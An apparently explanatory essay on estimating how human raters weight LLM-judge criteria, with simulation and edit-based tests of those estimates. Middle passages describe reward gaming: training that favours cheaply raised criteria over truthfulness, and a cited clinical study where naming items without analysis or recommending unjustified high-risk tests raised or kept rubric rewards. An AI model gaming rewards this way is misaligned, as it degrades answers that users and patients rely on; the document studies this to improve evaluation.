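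All 14 personas rated every response, so the analyst can check directly, without new data, whether personas weight the judges differently. The analyst can fit each persona's model separately on two halves of the data, then compare how well the weights agree between halves and between personas, as Cao and colleagues did for language models. If the weights agree much better within personas than between them, the report should give separate rankings or describe the groups.

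### From these responses to others

Weights can change with the source of the responses. Cao and colleagues tested a simple rule that always picks the response with more of one attribute. Picking the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in the Nectar dataset and 27% in PPE Best-of-K. Picking the response with the more correct final answer beat chance in all 17 datasets. The datasets used different kinds of raters and chose pairs in different ways, so the reversal for verbosity doesn't show that any rater's preference about length changed. But we can't use a verbosity weight from one dataset to infer the weight in the other.

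A developer who trains a chatbot to get high predictions is deliberately changing its responses. The training favours the changes that raise the prediction most for a given amount of training. Suppose one point of truthfulness adds 1 to the prediction and one point of clarity adds 0.3, and the same amount of training can raise truthfulness by 0.1 points or clarity by 0.5. The gains are 0.10 and 0.15, so training favours clarity, although truthfulness has more than three times the weight.

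*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about rewards that add up points for separate criteria, and tests it without any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward a lot, but naming only the topic didn't raise it at all. Recommending an unjustified high-risk test didn't lower the reward. Doctors would surely object to that edit, but no criterion forbade it, and this kind of reward can't reflect objections that its criteria don't cover.

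A judge's importance also depends on the responses used to fit the model. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that the fixed number of points assigned to a criterion reflects how much it should count, not how strongly it separates the responses being scored. If training makes every answer truthful, the truthfulness judge will have almost no importance in a model fitted to the new answers, because of the restricted range problem.

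Optimised responses can also score beyond the range of the training data. Past the highest training score, a forest's prediction stays flat and a spline may continue its last slope, but neither behaviour is learned from raters. Shapley values for the old responses don't help, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such attributions may not show even whether raising a score raises the prediction. The only real remedy is to collect new labels as the responses change.

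### Tests of a claim about values

A fitted ranking is still a good place to start because it gives testable predictions. If the slope for truthfulness is 1.9 between scores of 2 and 3, then correcting enough errors to move an answer from 2 to 3 should raise its rating by about 1.9. Without the fitted model, a researcher would have to guess which of ten qualities to test first.

**Planted weights.** This test asks whether the analysis could find the right weights if the raters really had them.

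1. Keep the real judge scores for every response.
2. Choose a set of weights, calculate a label for each response from them, and add enough noise to bring the best possible R² down to the level of the real model.
3. Run the whole analysis on these labels, including the search over settings and the importance measure.
4. Compare the recovered ranking with the planted one. Repeat this a few hundred times with new noise, and again with other weights.

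The other weights should include equal weights, the reverse of the published ranking, and a veto rule. Another useful test is to plant a weight on one judge, leave that judge out of the fit, and see which other judges its weight shifts to. If truthfulness ranks first whatever weights the researcher planted, the published ranking reflects the judges' scores rather than what the raters value.

The 1 − p measure used by Sprejer and colleagues would fail this test whenever a weak judge and a strong judge both had tiny p-values. Before estimating people's weights, Morris and colleagues ran this kind of check on simulated decision-makers whose weights and choice rules they knew.

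Passing the simulation test shows that the method can recover known weights from scores with these correlations, ranges and ties. It can't show that real raters follow any such rule, or that the judges measure what their rubrics name, because the simulation assumes the scores are correct. Failing is more informative, because a method that can't recover known weights won't recover unknown ones either.

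The harmlessness experiment described earlier, in which different raters score a response and a version edited to change one quality, extends to any judge. With a noise variance of 3.1, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 2.5. The mean difference over 200 pairs then has a margin of error of about ±0.35 points, which is small enough to detect a slope of half a point if the edit moves the judge's score by one.

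It is hard to edit an answer so that only one quality changes. Correcting a false claim, for example, may also make the answer longer or more cautious. The analyst should therefore run all the judges on the original and edited answers, measure the length of each, and include some edits that change only the wording. If those edits also change the ratings, wording is part of the effect.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, used a related test on a language model that predicted labels. They corrupted the inputs by increasing amounts and checked whether accuracy fell. It fell significantly in all four text datasets, but in only 49 of 138 classification tasks with tables of numbers. A model whose accuracy doesn't fall when its inputs are corrupted may not be using them much. They stress that passing the test covers only the kind of noise tested, and the same limit applies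 to tests that use edits.

An edit test can establish that a quality affects ratings, and by how much, for responses like those edited. It gives the strongest evidence of the three about what causes a rating, but it doesn't show whether raters value the quality or reward it by mistake. If raters score an answer higher after padding is added, a researcher can show them both versions side by side and ask whether they stand by the difference in ratings.

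New labels are more useful for estimating weights when they cover pairs on which the judges conflict. When one response beats another on every quality, any positive weights predict the same winner, so the label doesn't show how raters trade one quality against another. Pan and colleagues give an example with four criteria. One answer about getting to campus names two travel options and mentions cost, while the other picks a single option and is brief. With weights of 0.35 on each of the first answer's two strengths and 0.15 on each of the second's, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights reverses the result.

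Labels for such responses are far more informative than labels for ordinary ones. Take the two near-equal models from the earlier example, one that puts all the weight on truthfulness and one that splits it evenly with logical consistency. Their predictions differ by half the gap between the two scores. About one response in 40 has a gap of more than a point, and on these the squared difference between the predictions is nearly seven times the average. About 60 of them can therefore separate the two models as well as 400 ordinary responses. Finding 60 requires scoring about 2,400 responses, but judge scores usually cost much less than human labels.

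A large gap between two judges is sometimes a scoring error, so the judges should score the selected responses again before anyone labels them. People rather than language models should do the labeling. Pan and colleagues gave six language models the exact results of such comparisons, told them not to choose a winner when criteria conflicted, and banned majority voting. With step-by-step reasoning off or unavailable, the models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response in both presentation orders, it chose the one that won on more criteria. Reasoning almost eliminated the problem in the models tested with it. A simulated rater that counts criteria like this would produce nearly equal weights, whatever its persona is supposed to value.

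Conflict labels can show which of several fitted functions best matches the raters' trade-offs, but not whether the raters think that way. They would make it easy to tell a rater who goes by the weaker of two qualities from one who averages them, because the averaging equation predicts a rating 0.75 points too high for the first rater when the two scores are 2 points apart. But a rule nobody has thought to fit might match the labels just as well as the best fitted function.
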